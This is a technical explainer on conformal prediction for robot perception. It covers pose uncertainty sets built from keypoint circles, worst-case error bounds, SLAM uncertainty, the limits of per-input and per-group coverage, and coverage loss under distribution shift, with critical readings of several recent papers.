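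A second version of the score uses the mean and covariance of the 100 most probable pixels. It gives ellipses that are longer in the directions where the heatmap is more spread out.

Because the score takes the maximum over keypoints, all circles contain their keypoints at once with probability 1 − α, without a Bonferroni correction. However, one bad keypoint determines the score of the whole image, and enough such images make every circle larger. Yang and Pavone prove that the usual remedy for outliers in computer vision, a function that dampens large errors, has no effect here. Applying the same increasing function to every keypoint's weighted error preserves the order of the calibration images and leaves the prediction sets unchanged. Replacing the maximum with a sum would change the sets, but they would no longer split into one simple shape per keypoint.

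### From circles to poses

A pose consists of a rotation matrix R and a translation t. It moves a keypoint from its place Pₖ on the 3D model to the camera coordinates (X, Y, Z) = RPₖ + t, where Z is the depth. With focal length f and pixels measured from the image centre, the keypoint appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z). It lies within a circle of radius r around the pixel (u, v) if

(fX/Z − u)² + (fY/Z − v)² ≤ r².

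Multiplying by Z² removes the division:

(fX − uZ)² + (fY − vZ)² ≤ r²Z².

X, Y and Z are linear in the nine entries of R and the three of t, so each keypoint gives one quadratic constraint on the pose. A second constraint, Z > 0, keeps the keypoint in front of the camera. The pose uncertainty set contains all poses that satisfy every constraint. The true pose is in this set exactly when every true keypoint lies in its circle, so the pose has the same coverage as the keypoints.

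The set usually extends much further in depth than sideways. Suppose a flat sign 17 cm wide faces the camera from 100 cm away and appears 100 pixels wide. It has a keypoint at the midpoint of each side, and every circle has a radius of 10 pixels. If the sign doesn't turn, it can move only 1.7 cm sideways before a keypoint leaves its circle. But it could appear anywhere from 80 to 120 pixels wide, so it could be anywhere from 83 to 125 cm away.

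### The worst-case error

It is easy to check whether a given pose is in the set, but the constraints don't show how large the set is. Yang and Pavone first sample poses from the set. They pick one point in each of three circles, solve for the poses that would put the corresponding keypoints at those points, and keep the poses that satisfy all the constraints. A thousand attempts typically give about 100 valid poses, which they average into a single estimate.

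The method then finds the pose in the set that is furthest from the estimated pose, once for rotation and once for translation. If the set contains the true pose, the estimate's rotation and translation errors are at most these two distances. A controller, or a safety filter that checks a robot's proposed actions, can use these bounds.

Finding the furthest pose exactly is hard because the set is not convex. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two unknowns with a new unknown and collects these in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. It drops the requirement that the products all come from one pose. The search then covers a larger set, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one and the bound stays valid.

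Yang and Pavone used a second-order relaxation, which also includes products of up to four unknowns. Its rotation bounds were exact to within 0.1% on 99% of 8,784 test problems. Each bound took about 8 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot. The first-order version took about 0.1 seconds, but at α = 0.1 it never gave a rotation bound below 100°.

Sometimes no pose fits all the circles, so the set of poses is empty. If the 3D model and the camera's parameters are right, at least one true keypoint must then lie outside its circle. A robot can therefore recognise this kind of miss without knowing the true pose.

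### The test on eight objects

In Yang and Pavone's test on LineMOD Occlusion, the pose sets came close to their coverage targets of 90% and 60%, though the 1,214 test images included the 200 used for calibration, which slightly raised the measured coverage. They argue that the images are exchangeable because the camera positions are evenly spaced. This argument concerns only viewpoints, so the guarantee applies to new views of the same scene. It gives no reason to expect 90% coverage on a different table or in different light.

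Some of the rotation bounds were 180°, the most that two orientations can differ, so they excluded nothing. Yang and Pavone traced these bounds mostly to one object, an egg box that looks almost the same after half a turn. The people who labelled the dataset were probably inconsistent about which way round it was. The network's predictions often disagreed with the labels, so the egg box needed prediction sets about ten times larger than the other objects did.

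Yang and Pavone see the large uncertainty as an advantage because it alerts the user. However, coverage for the egg box was also near 90%, even though many of its labels were wrong. The guarantee is about agreement with the labels, which here required sets too large to be useful.

### Why the worst keypoint has to set the score

*Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) calibrates each keypoint separately at error level α. With ten keypoints and α = 0.1, the Bonferroni lower bound on the probability of covering all ten is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. If the errors were independent, all ten would be covered in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of images.

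With the calibration images removed from the LineMOD Occlusion test set, the separate regions covered 90.7% of keypoints, but the pose set contained the true pose in only 68.5% of cases. In drone footage of a remote-controlled car with seven keypoints, the figures were 90.9% and 56.5%. Shaikewitz and colleagues present this loss of coverage as a correction to Yang and Pavone's claim that pose coverage equals keypoint coverage. The claim is right for Yang and Pavone's own score, though, because that score takes the maximum over all the keypoints and so covers them jointly.

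Shaikewitz and colleagues then enclose the pose set in an ellipsoid. On LineMOD Occlusion, the ellipsoid contained the true pose in 91.1% of cases, close to the 90% target. They call the match a coincidence, because the ellipsoid is larger than the set it encloses. At α = 0.4, where the target is 60%, the ellipsoid contained the true pose in 45.8% of cases, and in only 19.5% in the drone footage. The ellipsoid step works with any keypoint radii, so taking the radii from a worst-keypoint score would restore the joint guarantee.

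They also tried rendered images as a more practical source of calibration data. For the household objects in the YCB-Video dataset, they calibrated on 2,000 rendered images and tested on real ones, and they warn that this may break exchangeability. Keypoint coverage was 93.0% at a target of 90%, but 47.4% at a target of 60%. Imprecise pose labels may explain part of the shortfall.

### Faster bounds

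*Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (Tang, Lasserre and Yang, 2023) computes simple shapes that are guaranteed to enclose the whole pose set, but its method, GRCC, is slow. *CLOSURE* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is faster but doesn't guarantee that its shapes enclose the whole set. It starts from sampled poses, moves them outwards in random steps until they reach the edge of the set, and fits the smallest ball around them. It does this separately for rotation and translation because degrees and metres have no common scale.

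SLUE, the ellipsoid method of Shaikewitz and colleagues, is also fast and keeps the enclosure guarantee. The times below are for LineMOD Occlusion but come from different computers, and CLOSURE ran on a graphics card.

| Method | Result | Sure to enclose the pose set? | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order semidefinite bound | Largest error of a given estimate | Yes | about 8 s |
| GRCC | Two balls | Yes | 75 s |
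| CLOSURE | Two balls | No | 0.19 s |
| SLUE, first order | Ellipsoid | Yes | 0.04 s |
| SLUE, second order | Ellipsoid | Yes | 0.55 s |

An ellipsoid suits a single camera better than a ball. In the example of the sign, a ball large enough to cover the range of depths has a radius of about 21 cm, so it also allows the sign to be 21 cm too far to the left, about twelve times what the circles allow. Shaikewitz and colleagues found that their translation ellipsoids were several orders of magnitude smaller in volume than the balls. For rotation, the second-order ellipsoids had no clear advantage. The first-order ellipsoids can be very loose in depth, and for one image of the toy duck the ellipsoid extended all the way to the camera.

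CLOSURE's balls can be too small because they enclose only the sampled poses. Gao and colleagues judged the underestimate to be very minor, since the radii averaged 93% of GRCC's for rotation and 98% for translation. But a ball with a similar radius can contain different poses if its centre is in a different place. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, drew 1,000 valid poses in each of six simulated problems. CLOSURE's balls contained between 10.4% and 87.1% of them, while GRCC's contained all of them.

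These problems involved matching 3D points, and Zeng and colleagues used CLOSURE's default settings. The true pose may also tend to lie near the middle of the set, in which case the balls would miss fewer true poses than these percentages suggest. Even so, a 90% guarantee for the pose set doesn't carry over to CLOSURE's balls.

Gao and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to FoundationPose, a network that outputs whole poses without keypoints. They calibrated on 200 images at α = 0.1, using the ten best pose hypotheses for each image. The uncertainty was around 4° and 8 mm, almost ten times smaller than with their keypoint-based networks. To put rotation and translation errors on one scale, they divided each by a quantile computed from the same 200 images that set the final threshold. This violates the proof's requirement that the score be fixed before calibration, but the effect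 is probably small because only two scaling numbers are involved.

### Measuring distance between poses

If a network outputs a pose directly, the score can be the distance between the predicted and true poses. The usual Euclidean distance subtracts one rotation matrix from the other, entry by entry. For two orientations that differ by an angle θ, it equals 2√2·sin(θ/2), which is 2.0 at 90° and 2.8 at 180°. Doubling the angle therefore increases the distance by only 41%. A geodesic distance follows the curved space of rotations and uses the angle itself. Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, combine it with the translation error:

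d = √(W_R·θ² + W_T·‖t − t̂‖²).

The weights W_R and W_T determine how many centimetres count as much as one degree. The choice between the two distances affects the prediction set only when the score includes translation as well as rotation. For rotation alone, the Euclidean distance always rises with the angle, so both scores rank the calibration examples in the same order and the argument that ruled out dampening functions applies again.

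Pathak and Seifi predicted the poses of wearable cameras in kitchens 10 to 30 frames ahead. For the two predictors that use images, the quarter of frames with the largest geodesic errors overlapped by only 15% to 26% with the quarter that had the largest Euclidean errors. In the recordings they examined, the camera moved about 1.6 to 3 times as far per frame in the geodesic group as in the Euclidean group. They conclude that the geodesic score identifies the physically harder frames, although a single threshold on that score covered only about 60% of the hardest quarter.

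But curvature alone can hardly explain such a small overlap, which is close to chance. Even at a rotation error of 60°, the straight-line and curved distances differ by only about 5%. More likely, the two scores weight translation and rotation differently, and a score that gives translation more weight would pick out frames in which the camera moved further.

Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025), in *Lies We Can Trust*, use the same geometry to predict where a wheeled robot will be after an action. Their prediction regions were smaller than those from existing approaches, in simulation and on a real robot. These regions cover errors in predicted motion but not errors in perception.

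### From one object to a whole map

In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while estimating its own pose within it. Errors accumulate because an uncertain pose makes new map points uncertain, and the robot uses those points to estimate its next pose. Zeng and colleagues track this uncertainty using polytopes, which are flat-sided regions described by linear inequalities. They start with a region around each 3D point the robot observes. They use these regions to compute the possible poses, then use those poses to compute the possible positions of new map points.

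The conformal step guarantees that the true position of a single 3D point, in the camera's coordinates, lies in its region with probability 1 − α. In the experiment on Replica, a set of photorealistic indoor scenes, the score was the mismatch between one pair of matching points in consecutive frames after correcting for the camera's true motion. The pose and map regions are certain to contain the true pose and map only if every point region they depend on contains its true point. Zeng and colleagues prove a probability only for one point, although they say that their regions contain the true values with a prescribed probability.

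The experiment used α = 0.01 and 15 matches for each pair of frames. By the Bonferroni argument, all 15 matches are covered with a probability of at least 85%. After seven pairs of frames there are 105 matches, and the guaranteed probability has fallen to zero. The true trajectory and map still stayed inside the computed regions, perhaps because misses tend to occur together and each step makes the regions larger than necessary. Scoring each pair of frames by its worst match, as Yang and Pavone do with keypoints, would cover all the matches in a pair with 99% probability.

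Zeng and colleagues assume that calibration and test scores are exchangeable, and argue that this holds in SLAM when both come from the same sensor, software and kind of environment. They don't model the dependence between consecutive frames, which remains even when the scores share a source. These frames show many of the same points, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

The calibration data came from three random trajectories with hundreds of frames each. Whole trajectories are more plausibly exchangeable than individual frames, but using them would leave only three calibration examples, and a finite threshold at α = 0.01 needs at least 99. Zeng and colleagues also used the true camera motion to discard bad matches, which a robot could not do in a new building.

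The regions also grow quickly as the robot moves. In the faster of the two methods for chaining poses, the rotation bounds add up, so an uncertainty of 0.5° per frame reaches 180° after 360 frames. Returning to a known place can shrink the regions. In simulation, this correction took about 30 seconds per frame, and computing the regions for new map points took another 9 seconds, so for now the method is suited to checking maps offline.

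## Why can a 90% guarantee still miss confident errors?

Prediction sets contain the truth in 90% of cases if the calibration and deployment images are exchangeable, the calibration set is large and the labels are right. A robot can still be wrong every time it meets a certain kind of scene, because the 90% is an average over all scenes.

Suppose 5% of the pallets in the warehouse are wrapped in reflective film, and the distance estimate for them is always off by more than the margin. If coverage is 94.7% in the other 95% of scenes, overall coverage is still 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem because it sets only how many scores lie above the threshold, not which scenes they come from.

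The average limits the size of such a blind spot. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, at least three quarters of inputs have coverage of 60% or more. Otherwise, more than a quarter would have a miss rate above 40%, which alone would push the average miss rate above 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%. At δ = 0.1 the bound falls to zero, so it allows a tenth of inputs to have no coverage.

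Uneven coverage also occurs in ordinary data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with α = 0.05. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.8%, close to the 5% target, but it was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam.

### Small margins where the model is confident

Input-scaled sets widen for uncertain inputs but shrink when the model is confident, so they can still miss confident errors. If calibration gives a threshold of 2, an image with a reported uncertainty of 0.30 m gets a margin of 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 m, and one with 0.05 m gets a margin of 0.10 m. If the second estimate is off by 0.6 m, the true value lies 0.5 m outside the prediction set.

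The fixed margin of 0.40 m would also have missed that error, but it would have covered a confident error of 0.3 m, which the scaled margin misses. Yang and Pavone's keypoint circles have the same weakness as the scaled margin, because a confident peak in the wrong place gets a small circle.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) similarly adapts masks to each image to make miss rates more even across images. The method keeps the smallest set of pixels that holds a calibrated share of the image's total predicted probability. This requires accurate probabilities, so the method first corrects the network's output using separate data. But the correction never changes the order of the pixels, so if the network gives an object almost no probability, the object's pixels are still the last to enter the mask.

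Scaling therefore helps only as far as the uncertainty estimate follows the actual error. Timans and colleagues found that scaling made coverage more even across object sizes. Colombo tested scaling on four standard datasets with α = 0.05 and found almost no change in how much coverage varied from input to input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the estimated variance in coverage was 0.007 with and without scaling, but scaling increased the average prediction set from 5.1 to 7.4 labels.

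However, this test could hardly have detected an improvement. Colombo estimated coverage near each input from a few neighbouring examples, about eight for CIFAR-10. With eight examples, chance alone gives the miss rate a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/8 ≈ 0.006, which is most of the 0.007.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

A robot's owner would ideally want 90% coverage for each individual image. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Vovk's version assumes that no exact input has a positive probability, which is roughly true of camera images. At almost every input, a regression method with this guarantee must return an infinitely large set with a probability of at least 1 − α. A classifier must include each label in its set with at least that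 probability, so with the 80 classes of COCO and α = 0.1, the average set would contain at least 72 labels.

The proof compares two scenarios that a method can't distinguish using the calibration data. Suppose a method calibrates on 1,000 examples and, for certain images, returns an interval of moderate length with 15% probability.

1. Among these images, choose a group so rare that a new image belongs to it with a probability of one in a million. Such a group exists because no single image has a positive probability. The chance that any of the 1,000 calibration examples belongs to it is at most 0.1%.
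2. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only within this group, where the true distance is now spread evenly over an enormous range.
3. The calibration data are the same in both worlds at least 99.9% of the time. In the second world, the method therefore still returns moderate intervals for the group with a probability of at least 14.9%.
4. Those intervals almost never contain the truth in the second world, so the miss rate within the group is above 10% and the guarantee fails.

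A method that keeps the guarantee in the second world must therefore also return enormous intervals in the first, at least 90% of the time. The remaining 10% allows for the textbook's all-or-nothing procedure, which is useless despite having exactly 90% coverage at every input.

The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, since an engineer can collect many examples of each. It also doesn't rule out methods that make assumptions, such as Lei and Wasserman's, whose coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow if the distribution is smooth enough. Coverage may also be nearly even across a particular robot's images, but the theorem means that no finite calibration set can guarantee this without further assumptions.

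### Coverage within groups

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, without having to name the groups. A crude method achieves this by using the error level αδ for all inputs. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 99.5% overall coverage. Even if every miss fell in one group, at most 0.5/5 = 10% of that group would be missed. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce sets that are much smaller on average than this one. The pallet robot would need at least 199 calibration images, and its margin would have to cover all but the most extreme errors.

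A guarantee for each group is easier to obtain if the engineer fixes the groups in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration examples into these groups and computes a separate threshold for each. If all the examples are exchangeable, those within each group are too, so the usual proof applies to each group. When Vovk calibrated genuine email and spam separately, their error rates became 5.1% and 5.2%. Timans and colleagues set box margins for each object class in this way, and Taylor and colleagues set separate confidence thresholds for each weather and lighting condition.

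The robot has to know which group's threshold to apply to a new case. If the groups are classes, it can test each candidate label against that label's own threshold. If they are types of scene, it has to recognise the group from the input. For example, it can't look up the margin for pallets wrapped in reflective film unless it can recognise the film.

Groups can also overlap, as when a pedestrian is both far away and in the dark. Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among all the groups the input belongs to, which is safe but tends to make the sets too large. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) instead fits a single threshold function with an adjustment for each group. The method also allows partial membership, for example when a scene has a 70% probability of being rainy. The error in each group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the average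 number of examples per group, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical group. With ten examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Its coverage has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, compared with three for the pallet robot's 99 images.

The number of labelled objects needed grows quickly when an engineer combines conditions. Four kinds of weather, day and night, five object classes and three distance ranges make 120 groups, which need 12,000 labelled objects at 100 per group. If the rarest group contains one object in a thousand, an engineer collecting at random needs about 100,000 objects to get 100 from that group.

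### Letting the data choose the groups

An engineer who doesn't know which scenes are difficult may prefer to group similar images automatically. Barber and colleagues show that the amount of data this requires depends on how rich the family of possible groups is. For example, a group could be all images within some distance of a given image, measured pixel by pixel. For greyscale images of 720 by 1,280 pixels, their theorem then implies that no method can do essentially better than the crude method with fewer than about 460,000 labelled examples. A useful method therefore has to describe each image with far fewer numbers than it has pixels.

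*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group of similar cases when predicting where a robot will be after its next action, a task that depends more on ice than on object detection. The method takes a camera image with a class label and depth for every pixel and projects the labels onto a map of the ground ahead. A neural network compresses this map to six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, along with the robot's velocity and action, to divide the cases into groups with similar prediction errors. The method uses separate data to set each group's threshold. Because the groups are fixed before this calibration, the guarantee holds within each one.

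In simulation, the robot crossed normal and slippery ground. With a single threshold at a 90% target, the prediction regions contained the robot's next state in 100% of cases on normal ground but only 62% to 72% on slippery ground. With the learned groups, the regions contained it in about 91% of cases on normal ground and 91% to 94% on slippery ground. Marques and Berenson calibrated the groups on maps other than the test map, but used data from the test map for the single threshold.

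Without the images, the tree had only velocity and action as inputs and could not separate the two kinds of ground. Coverage on slippery ground was 89% to 91%, but the regions on normal ground were about 60 times as large as necessary.

The method used between 176,000 and 242,000 simulated transitions, far more than most robots could collect with labels. Each group had to contain at least 300 of the examples that built the tree, which leaves roughly 130 for calibration. Marques and Berenson warn that some settings of the network and the tree give poor groups, which can reduce coverage below the target. A group that mixes ice with asphalt can have 90% coverage overall and much less on ice. The simulator also supplied perfect class labels. If a real segmenter confidently labelled ice as asphalt, the robot would use the threshold for asphalt.

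### Averaging over groups

When some groups are too small to have their own thresholds, an engineer can bound a weighted average of the group risks instead. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) chooses a single threshold after multiplying each calibration image's loss by its group's weight divided by the group's frequency, so rare groups with a high weight count for more.

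One test used street scenes from Cityscapes, with 400 images for calibration and a 10% limit on the share of missed pixels. The images were divided into three groups by how much of each image is road, and the highest weight went to images with little road, which tend to contain more objects.

| Threshold | Average loss | Loss in the worst group | Mask size relative to the true mask |
|---|---|---|---|
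| One for all images | 0.096 | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| One per group | 0.089 | 0.102 | 50.8 |
| One for all, weighted | 0.043 | 0.101 | 6.8 |

A single threshold met the target on average, but the loss in the worst group was nearly twice the allowed level. Using a separate threshold for each group fixed this but produced useless masks, because some groups had too few images. The groups also depend on the amount of road in the true mask, which a robot doesn't have, so it would have to group images by the predicted mask instead. The weighted method avoids this problem because it uses the same threshold for every new image.

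However, the guarantee covers only the weighted average. The model could miss every pixel in a group with a weight of 0.1, and the average could still be 0.1. High weights on rare groups also reduce the loss allowed on the calibration images. In a second test, on images of polyps, the images with the largest polyps made up 5% of the total and had a weight of 0.65, so one of them could contribute a loss of up to 0.65/0.05 = 13 instead of 1. With 400 calibration images, allowing for the worst case on the new image uses 13/401 ≈ 0.032, about a third of the 10% limit.

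### The hardest quarter of frames

Groups defined by the test errors themselves can also mislead. In their study of wearable cameras in kitchens, Pathak and Seifi sorted each person's test frames by pose error and called the quarter with the largest errors the hardest. A single threshold covered about 90% of all frames but only about 60% of the hardest quarter. Coverage of that quarter was below 90% in all 108 combinations of 12 people, three predictors and three prediction horizons. Pathak and Seifi conclude that this undercoverage is a fundamental property of single thresholds.

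Coverage is lower on the frames with the largest errors, but this follows from arithmetic alone. A single threshold misses exactly the frames with the largest errors. If it misses 10% of all frames, they all fall in the quarter with the largest errors, so coverage is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 60% in that quarter and 100% in the other three. Any predictor would give the same result, even one whose errors were purely random. In another of the reported experiments, overall coverage is 93.8%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.062/0.25 = 75.2% for the hardest quarter, close to the reported 75.1%.

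Coverage in the hardest quarter of frames ranged from 24% to 86% across people, which corresponds by the same formula to overall coverage of 81% to 96%. Calibration used the first half of each person's recordings and testing used the second half, so these differences probably reflect changes over time rather than a special difficulty with hard frames.

Their result with a difficulty estimate is more informative. They trained one network on 56,000 frames from one person to predict the size of the pose error from the image, and a second network to reproduce this prediction from the camera's motion alone. They scaled the pose errors by the predicted difficulty, calibrated the resulting score on a second person and tested it on four others. They used a simple predictor that assumes the camera keeps moving at the same velocity.

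For predictions 10 frames ahead, coverage in the hardest quarter rose from 75.1% to 92.9%, while overall coverage barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.5%. The misses were then spread almost evenly, with a miss rate of 7.1% in the hardest quarter and about 6.3% in the rest. At 30 frames ahead, coverage in the hardest quarter rose from 72.8% to 89.3%. These gains don't follow from arithmetic alone, because the estimate had to identify difficult frames without using their errors. Pathak and Seifi don't report how large the regions became, and they tested the estimate only with the constant-velocity predictor, whose errors depend directly on motion.

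### Counting confident errors without finding them

A network trained on past errors can detect the kinds of input that tend to cause them. A conformal wrapper is also calibrated on past errors, but at run time it can use only the model's output and whatever features the engineer has included in the score or the groups.

Suppose the pallet robot's calibration set contains 1,000 images. The model reports an uncertainty of 0.05 m on 400 of them, and 50 of those estimates are wrong by 0.6 m, which gives each a score of 0.6/0.05 = 12. With α = 0.1, about 100 scores can lie above the threshold, so the threshold could be 2 with all 50 confident errors and about 50 other scores above it. The confident errors are then among the 10% of misses that the guarantee allows, and the margin around each of those estimates is only 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m.

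An engineer who suspects confident errors can treat the 400 confident images as a separate group. The 50 errors make up 12.5% of this group, so a threshold with 90% coverage must include some of them, and the group's margin rises to 0.60 m. This bound is valid for the confident estimates, but the 350 correct ones get the same wide margin as the 50 wrong ones. If only 5% of the confident estimates had been wrong, a 90% threshold could have left out all the errors, and the engineer would have needed a lower α for this group to cover them.

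In either case, two images with the same estimate and the same reported uncertainty get the same prediction set, even if the estimate is right for one and 0.6 m off for the other. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs information that the model's output doesn't contain, such as a distance reading from a second sensor.

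## How much coverage is lost when conditions change?

The pallet robot can miss every pallet wrapped in reflective film and still reach 90% coverage, because only 5% of the pallets in its warehouse have film. It then covers 94.7% of the pallets without film. If a new customer wraps 30% of its pallets, and the network makes the same errors on each kind of pallet, coverage with the same 0.40 m margin falls to 0.7 × 0.947 ≈ 66%. The 90% guarantee no longer applies because the deployment data now differ from the calibration data, which is called distribution shift.

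### What can change

The film example is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A street robot calibrated mostly by day faces one when it starts working at night.

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a classifier's prediction sets omit the correct label for 8% of cars and 18% of bicycles. If 80% of the vehicles are cars and 20% are bicycles, coverage is 90%. If the split is even, coverage falls to 87%. Separate thresholds for cars and bicycles would prevent this loss by keeping coverage at 90% for each class.

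In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested both kinds of shift on microscope images of tissue with and without tumours. Coverage fell below its target on images from two clinics that had supplied no training or calibration data, and also when they kept the original clinics but changed the share of tumour images.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same image changes. The pallet robot judges distance partly by how large a pallet looks. If the warehouse switches to otherwise identical pallets that are two-thirds the size, a pallet that the robot places at 6 m is really at 4 m. Nothing in the images reveals the change, and the 2 m error is far larger than a margin of 0.40 m.

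Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, simulated a concept shift by twice changing the formula that links inputs to outcomes, without changing the inputs. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5% against a target of 90% and fell steeply after each change. The average loss was moderate because the method refitted its model at every step, gradually taking in data from the new conditions. A frozen detector with a frozen threshold would not recover this way.

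Fog can combine all three kinds of shift. It changes the images, it may keep cyclists at home, and a grey patch that would have been a wall in clear weather may be a lorry in fog.

### Far from the training data or far from the calibration data

Distribution shift threatens coverage only when the deployment data differ from the calibration data, though researchers also use the term for a mismatch with the training data. Suppose a detector trained in California is used on snowy roads in Norway. If the engineer calibrates it on labelled images of those roads, coverage holds, because the proof does not depend on how the network was trained. The detector makes larger errors in snow, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow. If the engineer instead keeps a threshold calibrated on Californian images, the calibration data no longer match the deployment data and coverage can fail.

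Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, tested a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. They used data from five outdoor scenes, training the network on four and testing it on the fifth, once for each scene. Coverage averaged 90.9% against a target of 90% and ranged from 89.5% to 94.5%, which they present as evidence that calibration survives distribution shift.

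However, they set the threshold with half of the data from the held-out scene and tested on the other half. Because the calibration and test data came from the same scene, the theorem predicts about 90% coverage however much the five scenes differ. Zhang and Alanwar argue that the guarantee requires only exchangeability, not identical distributions, but exchangeable examples always have identical distributions, since otherwise swapping two of them would change their joint distribution. To test calibration shift, they would have needed to set the threshold on the four training scenes and apply it to the fifth. The detection results on CODA have the same limitation.

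The size of the sets varied much more than the coverage. In a separate experiment with the same design, coverage was 89% in the ETH scene and 90% in the ZARA2 scene, but the boxes in the prediction sets had sides nearly five times as long in ETH. Some of this difference is probably because ETH is a harder scene, rather than because it is further from the training data.

Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage to its target by recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics, without retraining the network.

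### A bound on the loss

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. F(t) is the share of scores at or below t in the calibration conditions, and G(t) is the share in the new conditions.

1. The prediction set contains the truth exactly when the new score is at most q̂. In the new conditions, the coverage of this threshold is therefore G(q̂).
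2. "The score is at most q̂" is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most d. This gives G(q̂) ≥ F(q̂) − d.
3. F(q̂) is the coverage that the same threshold would have had without the shift. Averaged over calibration sets, it is at least 1 − α.
4. Average coverage in the new conditions is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

The argument holds only if the new case is independent of the calibration set. It also implies that a small shift can't raise coverage by much.

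The proof uses only the scores. If the owner paints the warehouse green, anyone can tell the new images from the old ones, so the distance between the two distributions of images is 1. But if the network's distance errors follow the same distribution as before, d is 0 for the scores and coverage doesn't change. Conversely, a smear on the lens that a person would hardly notice could make most of the errors larger. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) conclude from this that artificial calibration images don't have to be indistinguishable from real ones, as long as the network makes similar errors on both.

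### Two worked examples

Suppose 80% of a robot's frames resemble its calibration data and 20% come from a new condition, such as fog. The score distribution can differ from the old one by at most d = 0.2, so the bound gives coverage of at least 0.90 − 0.20 = 70%. In the worst case, the robot's prediction sets miss the true value in every foggy frame but still cover it in 90% of the others, so the actual coverage is 0.8 × 0.90 = 72%.

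The two-point difference arises because the bound allows for the possibility that the robot would otherwise have covered all the lost cases. In the mixture, fog replaces ordinary frames at random, and the robot would have missed a tenth of those frames anyway.

For the second example, suppose the pallet robot's distance errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A margin that covers 90% of them extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side. If the standard deviation doubles in poor light, the same margin extends only 0.82 new standard deviations on each side and covers about 59% of the errors. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.32, so the bound gives 58%, which is close to the true value.

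A shift raises the miss rate by a larger factor when the coverage target is stricter. At 90%, the doubled spread raises the miss rate from 10% to 41%, about four times as high. At 99%, it raises the miss rate from 1% to about 20%, some twenty times as high. The bound also becomes less useful at stricter targets, because it adds d to α. If an engineer sets α = 0.001 for pedestrians and one frame in a hundred comes from a new condition, the bound allows a miss rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target.

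Engineers can rarely calculate d. Estimating d requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and with enough of those, recalibrating would be simpler.

### Giving some calibration examples more weight

The bound above treats all the calibration data as draws from one distribution. Barber and colleagues prove a more general version, which also allows the calibration examples to come from different conditions or to depend on each other. The engineer gives each calibration example i a weight between 0 and 1, with larger weights for examples that should resemble the new case more closely. The new case has a weight of 1. Dividing all n + 1 weights by their sum gives the normalised weights w̃ᵢ. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration examples with that score or a lower one have a total normalised weight of at least 1 − α. Coverage is then at least

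1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and its distribution after example i and the new case are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the weights don't reduce coverage. Equal weights of 1 give ordinary split conformal prediction.

The proof adapts the argument about ranks. In any list of n + 1 scores, the entries above the weighted threshold hold at most α of the total weight, so an entry drawn at random according to the weights is above the threshold with probability at most α. Swapping the new case with the drawn entry puts the new score in that random place, and a swap with entry i can change the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ.

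For independent examples, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the score distributions of example i and the new case. dᵢ can be nearly twice d because swapping example i with the new case changes two places in the list. With d = 0.2 and equal weights, this general bound guarantees only about 54% coverage, compared with 70% from the simpler one.

The general version is more useful when conditions change over time. Suppose the examples are independent, conditions changed k labelled examples ago, and the weights shrink by 1% with each step into the past. The loss of coverage is then at most 0.99ᵏ, or 37% after 100 examples from the new conditions and 5% after 300. In the simulation with two sudden changes, weights like these raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% and made the intervals 14% wider.

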